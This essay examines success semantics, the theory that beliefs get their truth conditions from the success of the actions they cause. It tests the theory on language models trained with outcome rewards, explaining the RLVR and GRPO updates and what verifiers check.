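# Success semantics and outcome rewards: can training on real results fix what an AI system's beliefs are about?

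## Beliefs, text prediction and rewards for results

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about how beliefs get their truth conditions. According to the theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees the success of the actions that the belief and the believer's desires would together cause. The idea goes back to a short passage that the philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1927, and J. T. Whyte developed it into a general theory of belief from 1990 onwards.

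Ramsey's example was a chicken that avoids poisonous caterpillars, and most later examples have been people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a new case. They first learn to predict text. Developers then train many of them on results as well, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether a task gets done. If success fixes what beliefs are about, this training might fix what a model's internal states are about, even where text prediction would not.

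### What makes a belief true or false

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses a person who believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. This belief is about some cookies and a cupboard, and it represents the cookies as being inside the cupboard. Philosophers call this the belief's content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the term for any meaning-related property of a mental state, so even the concept of a dog has content, namely dogs. A concept on its own is neither true nor false, but a belief is one or the other because its content comes with a truth condition, a way the world must be for the belief to be true. Here the condition is that the cookies are in the cupboard.

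Desires also have content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to conform to it. The fulfilment condition of a person's desire for a cookie is that the person gets one.

Now suppose that a flatmate has eaten the last one. The belief has not changed, but it is false, and the person misrepresents the cupboard. Any theory of content has to allow for such errors, and the simplest theories do not. Martínez gives a toy theory, which nobody has held, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light causes a certain visual state, and so does a white wall under a hidden red bulb. On the toy theory the state therefore means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb", and someone fooled by the bulb has made no mistake. Something more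 is needed to make the red wall the content and the bulb a source of error. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, states the general problem by asking which natural, scientifically accessible facts give a man's judgement that the sun is bright its content.

According to success semantics, those facts are facts about action. The belief about the cookies, combined with a desire for one, causes the person to go to the cupboard. The trip has a success condition, which is how the world must be for the trip to achieve its goal. Leaving aside obstacles such as locked doors, that condition is that the cookies are in the cupboard. On this theory, the belief has its truth condition because the trip has that success condition. The theory also allows for error, since a person can act on the belief and find the cupboard empty.

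### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". Training goes through a body of text, often trillions of words long, and at each position adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model produces a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

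Next-token prediction trains a model to match the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle, training on that page raises the probability of the wrong year. Other pages usually outweigh the error, but that correction also comes from text. For reasons like this, Millière and Buckner judge that next-token prediction does not look, on its face, like a process that would make internal states be about the world beyond language. They also warn against assuming that a system that learned by predicting tokens does nothing else.

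### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, based on how well its actions turn out. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, although many implementations treat a whole response as one action. An outcome reward is a score that a procedure called a verifier computes from the result of an attempt. Engineers call training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

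Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this kind of training with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model first produces several responses, which differ because it samples tokens at random from the probabilities it computes. One response adds the eight primes correctly and gets 77. Another might count 1 as a prime and get 78, or forget 2 and get 75. The verifier extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. An update to the weights then makes the responses with better scores more probable and the others less probable. The cycle repeats over many problems, and Lambert notes that it can return to the same ones hundreds or thousands of times.

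Most models trained this way write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The score usually depends only on the answer, as in the objective used in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). The update therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to a correct answer, even if that reasoning was poor.

The rule for the update is called a policy gradient. In its basic form it is

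Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change to them, x is the problem, y is a response the model has produced, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make y more probable. α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A, the advantage, measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. When A is positive the step makes the response more probable, and when A is negative the step makes it less probable.

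Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 21* illustrates the difference between prediction and training on rewards with a program that classifies images of digits. In ordinary supervised training, each update raises the probability of the correct label from the training data. In the policy-gradient version, the program guesses a label, and the update that would raise the probability of that guess is multiplied by 1 if the guess was right and by 0 if it was wrong. The correct label affects the update only through this multiplier.

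The formula also contains no terms for how the environment works. Suppose an attempt consists of many actions, with responses from an environment in between. The log probability of the whole sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. Training therefore doesn't require a theory of why an attempt succeeded, and any program that returns a number can serve as the verifier.

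It also follows that the reward is not normally an input to the policy. It multiplies the update after the attempt is over. *Models don't get reward*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this point to challenge the common picture of a dog working for biscuits. The model acts, separate code computes a score, and training uses that score to adjust the weights slightly before the next attempt. Commenters on the essay added qualifications. Some algorithms train a second component on the rewards to estimate how well an attempt is going, and this component often shares weights with the policy. In one design, the Decision Transformer, the reward is an input. A coding agent may also run tests during an attempt and receive the error messages as text. Those messages are input to the policy, but the final score that drives the update is not.

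### One group of eight attempts

A widely used version of the rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, give the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

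Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the primes problem and two of them end in 77. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

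Other splits of the group give other numbers:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, learning depends on some attempts doing better than others in the same group. A rare success is strongly reinforced, while a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails provides no learning signal. Adding the same amount to all eight rewards would also change nothing. GRPO applies the same score to every token in a response, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to filler. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities.

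### What the verifier checks

The simplest verifier is a stored answer key. Someone writes down the right answer in advance, and a program compares the model's final answer with it. The program has to convert notation or do some algebra first, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings. The reward depends on the subject matter only through the key, so if the key gave 78 for the primes problem, 78 would earn the reward.

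An executed check runs the response. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and unit tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. No reference solution is needed, and two quite different programs can both get full marks. Proof checkers such as Lean similarly test whether a formal proof establishes its stated theorem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run of this kind, with groups of eight, that made roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proofs of correctness. The reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification, so a rising score did not by itself mean more verified programs.

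A verifier can also check for a change in an environment. The system takes a series of actions and is scored on the resulting state, such as whether the game is won or the calendar now shows the meeting at the new time. The environment may be simulated or live. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) mentions OpenWebRL, a system that checks results against the live web, and points out that training against an old saved copy can reward an agent for confidently retrieving an outdated fact. These checks overlap with executed checks, since a coding agent changes files in a sandbox and a test suite then runs on the resulting files.

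Gupta and Joshi also count language models that grade a response against a reference as verifiers. These are a less clear case of a reward for results, because the score depends on another model's judgement. Simpler verifiers make mistakes too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the method's key advantage is that no learned reward model stands between the system and the truth, though it grants that a wrong solution may still pass. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, give this problem far more weight, arguing that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

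### Outcome training in 2026

According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Gupta and Joshi report that it is now the basis of most open reasoning models, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training mathematical reasoning after text prediction. Developers also use it for much more than single answers. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes reinforcement learning in five domains, including software engineering, terminal use and web search, with tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applies verifiable rewards to tool use. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) have published training environments, each pairing tasks with verifiers, for others to use. Reinforcement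 learning from human feedback, an older method that developers still use alongside this one, scores responses with a model that has learned which ones people prefer.

Suppose that training on the primes problem and thousands like it has shaped some internal state of a model, and that this state now leads the model to answer 77. Success semantics would give the state a truth condition if the answer counts as an action and the reward marks its success. Do the answer and the reward meet these conditions? If so, does the truth condition concern prime numbers, a question text prediction alone had left open, or only what the verifier accepts?

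## How success is supposed to fix the truth condition of a belief

Ramsey presents the idea in his half of *Facts and Propositions*, a symposium with Moore (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). He writes that one can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. The chicken has no word for poison, but Ramsey suggests that its behavior is linked to poison by when it is useful. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, since the chicken escapes an illness if they are and misses a meal if they are harmless. Ramsey proposes that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p, and that this belief is true if p is the case.

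In this example the belief is the chicken's behaviour. Later versions of the theory treat a belief as an inner state that causes behaviour, so they can also cover beliefs that nobody acts on.

Ramsey made only modest claims for the idea. He warns that an exact analysis would be very difficult, then turns to beliefs that people express in words, images or other symbols and consciously assert or deny. Nanay reads this as an explicit refusal to extend the idea to such beliefs. That reading is a little strong, because Ramsey says of the chicken's kind of belief that "it is not what I wish to discuss here", and he ends the paper with a looser, related thesis. He says he is certain that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead, "but of nothing more definite".

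The thesis that came out of this passage, which Dokic and Engel (2004) and others call Ramsey's Principle, concerns what gives a belief its truth condition. It does not define truth. For Ramsey, putting "it is true that" in front of a statement adds nothing to its meaning, and the hard problem is what makes a judgement a judgement that p. Dokic and Engel insist on the same distinction in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*.

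### Why any desire

Whyte turned the suggestion into a theory of all beliefs. In his 1990 formula, as Nanay quotes it, a belief's truth-condition is "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by ..." that the belief would cause when "combined with that desire". Whyte replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of a desire, so an action can succeed even if the person wanted something harmful.

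The word "any" matters because a single desire can give the wrong truth condition. Suppose that the person who believes that the cookies are in the cupboard simply wants something sweet. The trip to the cupboard would also succeed if someone had swapped the cookies for chocolate, so judged by this desire alone, the truth condition would be that there is something sweet in the cupboard. But if the person wants to move the cookies into a tin, the same belief causes a trip that would fail if the cupboard held only chocolate. If the person wants no cookies in the house, the belief causes a trip that ends at the bin. The location of the cookies matters to all of these trips, even though their goals differ. As Dokic and Engel put it, the truth condition is whatever has to hold for success whichever goal the person pursues.

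The word "would" widens the range further, to actions that the person never performs. Shojaeenejad's (2017) thesis *Success Semantics* gives the example of a belief that there is a desk in one's room. Combined with a desire to have exactly one desk, this belief would cause the person to turn down a second if offered one. That is true even if nobody ever makes the offer.

The philosopher Jake Chandler points out that, because the theory is this general, it needs the fulfilment conditions of every desire a belief could combine with, not just those of the simple desires that Whyte tried to explain independently of belief.

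### The other beliefs behind an action

Shojaeenejad also describes someone who correctly believes that they own a laptop, wants to work on it and goes home to do so, but the laptop is at a friend's house. The true belief about owning it did not guarantee success, because the trip also depended on a false collateral belief, that the laptop was at home. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, argues more generally that even someone who grasps a fact correctly may have an "indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect her action.

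Ramsey had already seen the difficulty. In a book he left unfinished in 1929, he wrote that no particular action comes from one belief alone, since actions result from a person's desires and "the whole system of his beliefs" (quoted in Rumfitt 2016, *Tempered Pragmatism*).

Whyte's answer, as Shojaeenejad explains it, starts with whole sets of beliefs. Suppose someone wants bread and believes that the nearby shop is a bakery, that it is open now, that bread costs about $3 and that they have $3. Together these beliefs cause a walk to the shop, and the walk's success condition belongs to the whole set. To find the truth condition of the first belief alone, Whyte compares all the possible sets that could contain it and takes what their success conditions have in common. In another such set, the same person may want to learn a bread recipe and believe that a friend works at the shop, so the belief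 that the shop is a bakery helps cause a phone call to the friend.

Let p be that the shop is a bakery, q that it is open, and r that the friend works there. If everything else is in order, the walk succeeds when p and q hold, and the call succeeds when p and r hold. The letter p appears in both descriptions, but that doesn't establish what the two cases have in common, because the letters are only notation. The theory has to recover p from the situations in which each action would succeed.

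| Bakery (p) | Open (q) | Friend works there (r) | Walk succeeds | Call succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | either | either | no | no |

The strongest condition that holds whenever either action succeeds is "p and (q or r)". It holds in the top three rows but not in the fourth, where the shop is a bakery but is shut and the friend works elsewhere. The belief that the shop is a bakery is true in that row, but a belief with the truth condition "p and (q or r)" would be false. Requiring a condition that guarantees the success of both actions also gives the wrong answer. Both succeed only in the top row, so the condition becomes "p and q and r".

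The standard reply comes closer to fixing the truth condition by holding the collateral beliefs fixed. As Nanay states it, the content of a belief is what guarantees the success of one action if certain collateral beliefs are true, of another action if certain others are true, and so on. In the rows where the shop is open, the walk succeeds exactly when the shop is a bakery, and the same is true of the call in the rows where the friend works there. Neither action tests the fourth row, because both collateral beliefs are false in it, so further actions with different collateral beliefs have to cover it.

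### Circularity and simultaneous equations

This method picks out rows by using q and r, the contents of two other beliefs, but the question was what gives beliefs their contents. Rumfitt raises this problem against a related proposal by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who wants to stay dry, and believes that they have to go out, puts on a hat. Someone who wants to do public penance, and believes that getting drenched in public is the best way to do it, stands bareheaded in the marketplace. The same unknown belief contributes to both actions, and one can work out that it is the belief that it is raining, but only by taking the contents of the other beliefs as given.

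The solution is to treat every content as unknown and solve for all of them together. D. H. Mellor, whose version of the theory Rumfitt also examines, compares beliefs, desires and actions to force and mass in Newton's physics, where the laws connecting force and mass define them jointly. Shojaeenejad explains how such a definition could work, using a method associated with Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. We first write down the whole theory of what the person's beliefs and desires would lead them to do, and under what conditions these actions would succeed. We then replace each name of a belief or desire with a variable, which leaves only the claim that there are states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that combine in these ways. The belief that the shop is a bakery is whichever state fills the place of x₁, and the definition doesn't assume that this state already had a content.

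That seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, provided that something independent determines when a desire is fulfilled, as Whyte's separate account of desire is meant to do. But equations that are not circular can still have more than one solution. For example, xy = 6, xz = 10 and yz = 15 are three equations in three unknowns, and both (x, y, z) = (2, 3, 5) and (x, y, z) = (−2, −3, −5) satisfy them.

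Beliefs can behave in the same way. Take three beliefs and three actions, each of which depends on a different pair of the beliefs. Suppose that the actions succeed under the conditions "p and q", "p and r" and "q and r". The obvious solution gives the beliefs the truth conditions p, q and r. Another solution gives them these:

- "p and (q or r)"
- "q and (p or r)"
- "r and (p or q)"

Any two of these conditions are jointly equivalent to the corresponding two letters. For example, the first and second conditions both hold exactly when p and q both hold. So we can't use the three actions to distinguish the two solutions.

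Actions of the right kind can separate the truth conditions of the two beliefs. Suppose the person would also act on the belief that the shop is shut, going there with a camera to photograph a bakery with no customers in it. That outing succeeds if the shop is a bakery and is not open (p and not-q). The condition common to this outing and the walk for bread is "p and (q or not-q)", which is just p. If each belief in a pair can work with the other belief and also with its opposite, there are four kinds of action to compare, and only one assignment of truth conditions fits all four. Whyte's instruction to consider every possible set of beliefs would cover such cases.

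The solution therefore depends on how flexibly a believer can recombine its states. Shojaeenejad sees this as an advantage of the theory, because it explains why rocks, tree rings and bacteria do not have beliefs about particular things. It also sets a standard for less obvious candidates, including language models. If a state only ever affects behaviour together with one other state, the two have a joint success condition, and nothing determines which part of it belongs to which state.

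### Success by luck

In the table, each action could succeed in only one way, but real actions often succeed by accident. In one of Rumfitt's cases, a person who wants cider walks to a pub in the belief that it is open. It is closed, but a friend in the car park happens to hand over a bottle, so the desire is fulfilled even though the belief was false.

Rumfitt uses the case against Mellor, who holds that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for getting the cider "in its circumstances". If these are just the circumstances in which the person gets cider if and only if the pub is open, the claim is empty. Rumfitt reads Mellor as meaning the circumstances in which the belief and the desire are each needed, and together enough, to cause the walk. The claim is then false. An open pub isn't necessary, because the friend may still turn up with a bottle, and it isn't sufficient, because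 the person may be penniless despite believing that they have money.

The penniless drinker is less of a problem for the simultaneous solution, which considers only cases in which the collateral beliefs are true. The bottle in the car park is harder, because all the other beliefs might be true. Whyte's formula says that the truth of a belief guarantees success, which allows for success without truth, so the car park case does not refute it directly. But the case raises the question of why the truth condition is not the broader "the pub is open, or a friend is waiting outside with cider", since that would also guarantee a drink.

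The range of desires also helps here. Someone with the same belief might want to play darts or get out of the cold, and a bottle in the car park would not help with either. Each desire has its own lucky alternatives, and very few of them would satisfy every desire the belief could combine with. Dokic and Engel treat useful false beliefs in much the same way, by considering the actions a belief would lead to as well as those it has led to. They mention David Papineau's example of the belief that one will not be injured in a coming fight, which can make people fight better even when it is false. The same belief would also lead someone to leave their armour at home, and that goes well only if the belief is true. A record of past successes can therefore be a poor guide to a belief's truth condition if the same lucky alternative was available every time.

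### Partial belief

So far we have considered only beliefs held without doubt, but many beliefs are weaker. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5 and can take a bet that pays $500 if the day stays dry and costs $100 if it rains. The expected gain is 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 100 = $200, so a person who wants money takes the bet, which succeeds if it does not rain. Read literally, Whyte's formula gives this half-belief in rain the truth condition that it will stay dry.

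Restricting the theory to fairly confident beliefs does not help. In *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, Tang describes an agent that gives a probability of 0.7 to there being food on its right and otherwise expects food on its left. It may still go left if the food there would be much better. If that food would be three times as good, for example, going left is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7 for going right. If the probability rises to 0.8, going left is worth only 0.6, against 0.8 for going right, so the agent goes right. The agent still partly believes that the food is on its right, but its action now succeeds if the food is on the right instead of the left. In other cases, success does not depend on whether the belief is true. In an example that Dokic and Engel take from Whyte, someone who half-believes that it will rain stays at home to avoid a wet picnic, and this succeeds whether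 or not it rains.

Whyte replied that the formula applies only to full beliefs, by which he meant certainties. To find the truth condition of a partial belief, one asks which actions it would lead to "if it were a full belief" (quoted by Tang) and what would make those actions succeed. This gives the right answer for the bet, because someone certain of rain would turn it down, and turning it down is the better choice only if it rains. Dokic and Engel defend the reply by arguing that a belief must have a content before anyone can say how strongly a person holds it. On their view, decision theory, which assigns strengths to beliefs, already presupposes Ramsey's Principle.

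Tang has two objections. The first is that a state of 0.7 confidence has that level of confidence essentially, so it makes no sense to suppose that the same state were a certainty. That seems answerable if the state is, say, a pattern in the brain that could grow stronger and remain the same pattern. The second, more serious objection is that to work out what a partial belief would cause if it were a full belief, one has to know which full belief it would become. Presumably it would become the one with the same content, but that content is what the theory had to explain. Treating the state as a brain pattern does not remove this difficulty, because success semantics has given no reason to think that a pattern keeps its content as it grows stronger.

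Lewis's alternative does not need to start with certainties. It assigns strengths of belief and desire together, choosing the ones on which the agent's behaviour has the highest expected value. Tang argues that if such an account works for partial beliefs, it will also cover certainties and make two rival theories of content, Robert Stalnaker's and Ruth Millikan's, unnecessary. The same argument applies to Whyte's theory, unless its defenders can explain what makes a partial belief about rain a belief about rain without first turning it into a certainty.

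## When true beliefs still lead to failure

A person who wants a cookie can fail to get one even if all their beliefs are true. Suppose they correctly believe that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard and that the kitchen is on the first floor, but the cupboard door is locked and they have never thought about the lock. Nanay uses this case to explain an objection that the philosopher Robert Brandom published in 1994. False collateral beliefs can't explain the failure, because the person has none. The trip's success depended on an obstacle condition, a fact that affects whether an action succeeds but that the agent has no belief about.

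Dokic and Engel quote Brandom's point that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to an agent's success. Under Ramsey's Principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees success. If the cookies being in the cupboard doesn't guarantee success, the truth condition has to be something stronger, such as the cookies being in a cupboard that opens. But that seems to be the wrong truth condition, because the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard is still true when the door is locked.

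Perhaps the person also falsely believed that the door was unlocked. Dokic and Engel show why this is hard to establish with the example of someone who tries to lift a glass that is glued to the table. The attempt shows that this person did not believe the glass was glued, but not that they believed it wasn't, since they may never have considered the question.

One extra belief would not be enough in any case. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) describes someone who correctly believes that they poured water into a flask, but goes thirsty because the flask has a hole in it. The cap might also have been stuck, or something in the flask might have made the water undrinkable, and one can always think of more obstacles. The philosopher John Perry gives the example of gravity. If it were much weaker, the water would fly out of a raised glass and into the drinker's face, yet people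 reach for glasses without holding any beliefs about gravitational forces.

Dokic and Engel point out that Ramsey could have accepted the stronger truth condition, which covers every obstacle. They think this response is correct but doesn't go far enough, because it conflicts with what people ordinarily take their beliefs to be about. For example, it would make a belief that there is water in the glass partly about glue and gravity.

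### A belief that nothing is in the way

Whyte replies that people do have a belief that covers all the obstacles at once, a general belief that nothing will impede the action. For the trip to the kitchen, this is the belief that the trip will succeed if the person is right about where the cupboard and the cookies are. When the door is locked, that belief is false, so the failure does come from a false belief.

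Nanay replies with a dilemma about the no-impediment belief. Whyte thinks people have this belief, since nobody would walk to a cupboard they thought they couldn't open. But this shows only that the person doesn't believe there is an impediment. Even if acting does require some further state of mind, it could be just the thought that the attempt has a chance, since people often try things without being sure they will work. That thought doesn't guarantee success even when it is true.

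Alternatively, Whyte could define the no-impediment belief as whichever belief would guarantee success when added to the others. Nanay objects that this makes the theory empty, and Brandom had already made much the same point. If the person's other beliefs have the contents B₁, …, Bₙ, the no-impediment belief has the content "if B₁, …, Bₙ, the action will succeed". If all these beliefs are true, it follows by logic alone that the action will succeed. This would still follow if B₁ were "Paris is in France", so the guarantee does not constrain the content of the belief we started with.

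González de Prado Salas thinks this criticism is too quick and defends Whyte against it. Each guarantee may be trivial on its own, but comparing several need not be. Suppose the belief about the cookies can prompt two actions, fetching one and telling a flatmate on the phone where they are. Each action succeeds if the cookies are in the cupboard and nothing prevents that action. A locked door can interfere with the fetching and a dead phone battery with the call, while the location of the cookies matters to both. We can learn this by comparing the guarantees, even though each is true by definition.

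This seems right, and it answers the charge of emptiness. It doesn't answer the other half of the dilemma, since it gives no reason to think that people have no-impediment beliefs. It also works only if different actions face different obstacles.

### What a successful action lets the agent know

Dokic and Engel try to show that agents have the beliefs they need without having to form them. They start with perception. Someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining can't know this if their eyes are faulty or they are dreaming. Dokic and Engel argue that the person doesn't have to check their eyes first, because seeing the rain also puts them in a position to know that their eyes are working, if they ever consider the matter. They call this implicit knowledge. The person has not formed the belief, but their experience would justify it if they did.

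They then extend the idea to action with the Principle of Pragmatic Closure. If I am intentionally doing something, and some claim implies that I am not doing it, then I know at least implicitly that the claim is false. For example, I don't have to inspect the bottom of a glass before I pick it up. Picking it up puts me in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table, and the same goes for every other obstacle that would have stopped me. The agent therefore doesn't need an endless list of beliefs about possible obstacles.

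González de Prado Salas replies that this implicit knowledge is available only when the action succeeds. As Dokic and Engel themselves say, "doing" something in the principle implies succeeding at it. The person whose glass is glued down is not lifting it, so they have no implicit knowledge that the glass is free, and no experience that would justify believing it. At most, the failed attempt justifies believing that something was in the way, which is true. But Brandom's objection is about actions that fail, and Ramsey's Principle needs a false belief in those cases.

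Dokic and Engel could say that they meant only that an agent is sure to succeed if it has all the relevant beliefs, or the means of forming them. They do say that their principle concerns all the warranted beliefs accessible to an agent, including ones the agent doesn't hold. But this would still not explain the locked cupboard or the leaking flask, so the defence seems to fail.

Another of their suggestions comes closer to providing the false belief. They say an agent may perceive a glass as something to drink from, and this perception would be false if the glass were stuck. González de Prado Salas accepts that success conditions could identify the content of such a perception, which is roughly that drinking from this glass will work now. That may even be the right account of what some animals represent. But success semantics is supposed to explain beliefs like "the glass contains water",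 and it isn't clear how to get from the first content to the second.

### Two things to do with boiling water

González de Prado Salas argues that even if agents somehow had beliefs that ruled out every obstacle, it would still be hard to extract the truth condition of any single belief. In his main example, someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. They might use the water to cook fresh pasta or to calibrate a thermometer to 100 °C, and various things could go wrong.

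| What is wrong | Cooking the pasta | Calibrating the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| The pasta is rotten | fails | succeeds |
| The water is salty | succeeds | fails |
| The air pressure is extremely low | fails | fails |
| Someone knocks the pot over a second later | fails | fails |

Salt spoils the calibration because it raises the boiling point. Seawater boils at about 100.5 °C, which is still hot enough to cook pasta. Very low pressure lowers the boiling point so far that neither the calibration nor the cooking works.

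Comparing the two actions removes some of the obstacle conditions from the belief's content. Calibrating the thermometer doesn't require sound pasta, and cooking doesn't require fresh water. But both require adequate air pressure and a pot that stays upright, so these two actions leave open whether the belief's truth condition is that the water is boiling, or that it is boiling at adequate pressure in a pot that nobody is about to knock over.

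A third action can help. If the person wants to show a child what bubbling water looks like, low pressure does not matter, so the pressure condition drops out. The general rule is that an obstacle condition drops out only if the belief would prompt some action that could succeed without it. Let b be the condition that the water is boiling and c some obstacle condition that every action shares. Each action then has a success condition of the form

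b and c and (whatever else that action requires)

The candidates "b" and "b and c" fit every action equally well, and adding more actions of the same form doesn't change that. Only an action that could succeed without c would distinguish them.

González de Prado Salas doubts that every obstacle condition is guaranteed to drop out. In his most extreme case, a wizard casts a spell that thwarts exactly those actions the person would base on this belief. All of these actions can succeed only if the spell is absent, so that condition does not drop out. Dismissing the case as too silly to count would require a reason why far-fetched conditions can't be part of a belief's content, and success conditions don't supply one.

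His more ordinary cases are at least as damaging to the theory. Young children and animals use a given representation for only a few purposes, probably too few to remove all the obstacle conditions. Even an adult in the 11th century, who had perfectly good beliefs about chairs, could not easily have conceived of using a chair without gravity. If every action such a person would base on a belief about a chair depends on gravity, the theory cannot exclude gravity from the belief's truth condition.

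Adding actions that the person would never in fact perform doesn't settle what their beliefs are about, because there are many ways to extend what someone is disposed to do, and they give the beliefs different contents. Nothing about the person determines which extension to use.

González de Prado Salas also considers Brandom's suggestion to compare the belief's actions with actions that come from other beliefs. We would treat anything they all require, such as gravity, as background and subtract it. This can remove too much. The beliefs that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the tea is in the cupboard both lead to actions that require a cupboard, yet the cupboard is part of what each belief is about. The method can also remove too little, since an obstacle condition may affect all the actions from one belief without affecting the actions from other beliefs.

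### Explaining success instead of guaranteeing it

Blackburn gives up the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. On his view, when an action succeeds other than by accident, it does so partly because the world was as the agent represented it. The locked cupboard is not a counterexample, because the trip failed and there is no success to explain.

He also applies the view to parts of thoughts. As González de Prado Salas quotes him, an element of a thought refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing that element succeed, they typically do so "at least partly because of something about" that thing. The element that stands for the cookies can occur in the thoughts that they are in the cupboard, that they are stale and that they belong to a flatmate. Facts about the cookies help explain success in all three cases. One advantage of starting with the parts is that many complete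 thoughts rarely or never lead to action, but their parts also occur in thoughts that do.

*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* illustrates theories of this kind with the concept of snow, which they say refers to snow because of the distinctive role it plays in helping actions that concern snow to succeed. The paper emphasizes that these theories use the success of actions to explain the truth of beliefs. Blackburn may therefore seem to be arguing in a circle, using truth to explain success and success to explain truth. He can avoid this if the explanation of a successful action mentions the snow itself but not the truth of anyone's belief about it.

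Obstacle conditions cause trouble here too. When a bird catches a flying insect, the insect's position and the state of the air both help to explain the catch. If everything the bird does based on its representation of the insect depends on the same atmospheric conditions, those conditions are present in every success, just as the insect is. Blackburn suggests using explanations that contrast one case with another, so that we don't end up always referring to oxygen or gravity. González de Prado Salas replies that the air may not affect everything the bird does, such as hunting for worms under water, so contrasting cases won't exclude it as a general background condition.

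Counting only the facts that a good explanation would mention doesn't help much either. Someone who studies the aerodynamics of bird flight will mention the air, while someone else may explain the same catch without mentioning the insect's path, even though the bird may well represent that path. The choice of facts depends on who is asking, which presumably has no effect on what the bird represents. Blackburn also needs a way to pick out typical, non-accidental successes without relying on what the agent represents, and counting frequent successes is arguably not enough. González de Prado Salas doesn't regard these arguments as decisive, but they do show that the theory now depends on an account of explanation that it still lacks.

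### Raising the chance of success

Nanay also gives up the guarantee, and he applies the theory much more narrowly, only to what he calls pragmatic representations rather than to beliefs. These are the states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open the hand far enough, and its weight to lift with the right force.

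Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration from some science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then try to throw a basketball into a basket. They miss to the left at first, but adjust after several throws. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. While they readjust, according to him, their throws change but their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, so something other than those beliefs must guide the throws.

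The correctness of a pragmatic representation doesn't guarantee success, but it makes success more probable:

P(success | the representation is correct) > P(success | the representation is incorrect)

Nanay distinguishes a weak and a strong sense in which a correct representation makes success more likely. In the weak sense, this depends on the person's other beliefs. A true belief that the cookies are in the cupboard makes someone more likely to get one, but not if they think the cupboard is in the garage. In the strong sense, correctness raises the probability of success "regardless of whatever else is going on in my mind". For example, representing an apple's location correctly makes a grasp more likely to succeed, however confused the person is about other things.

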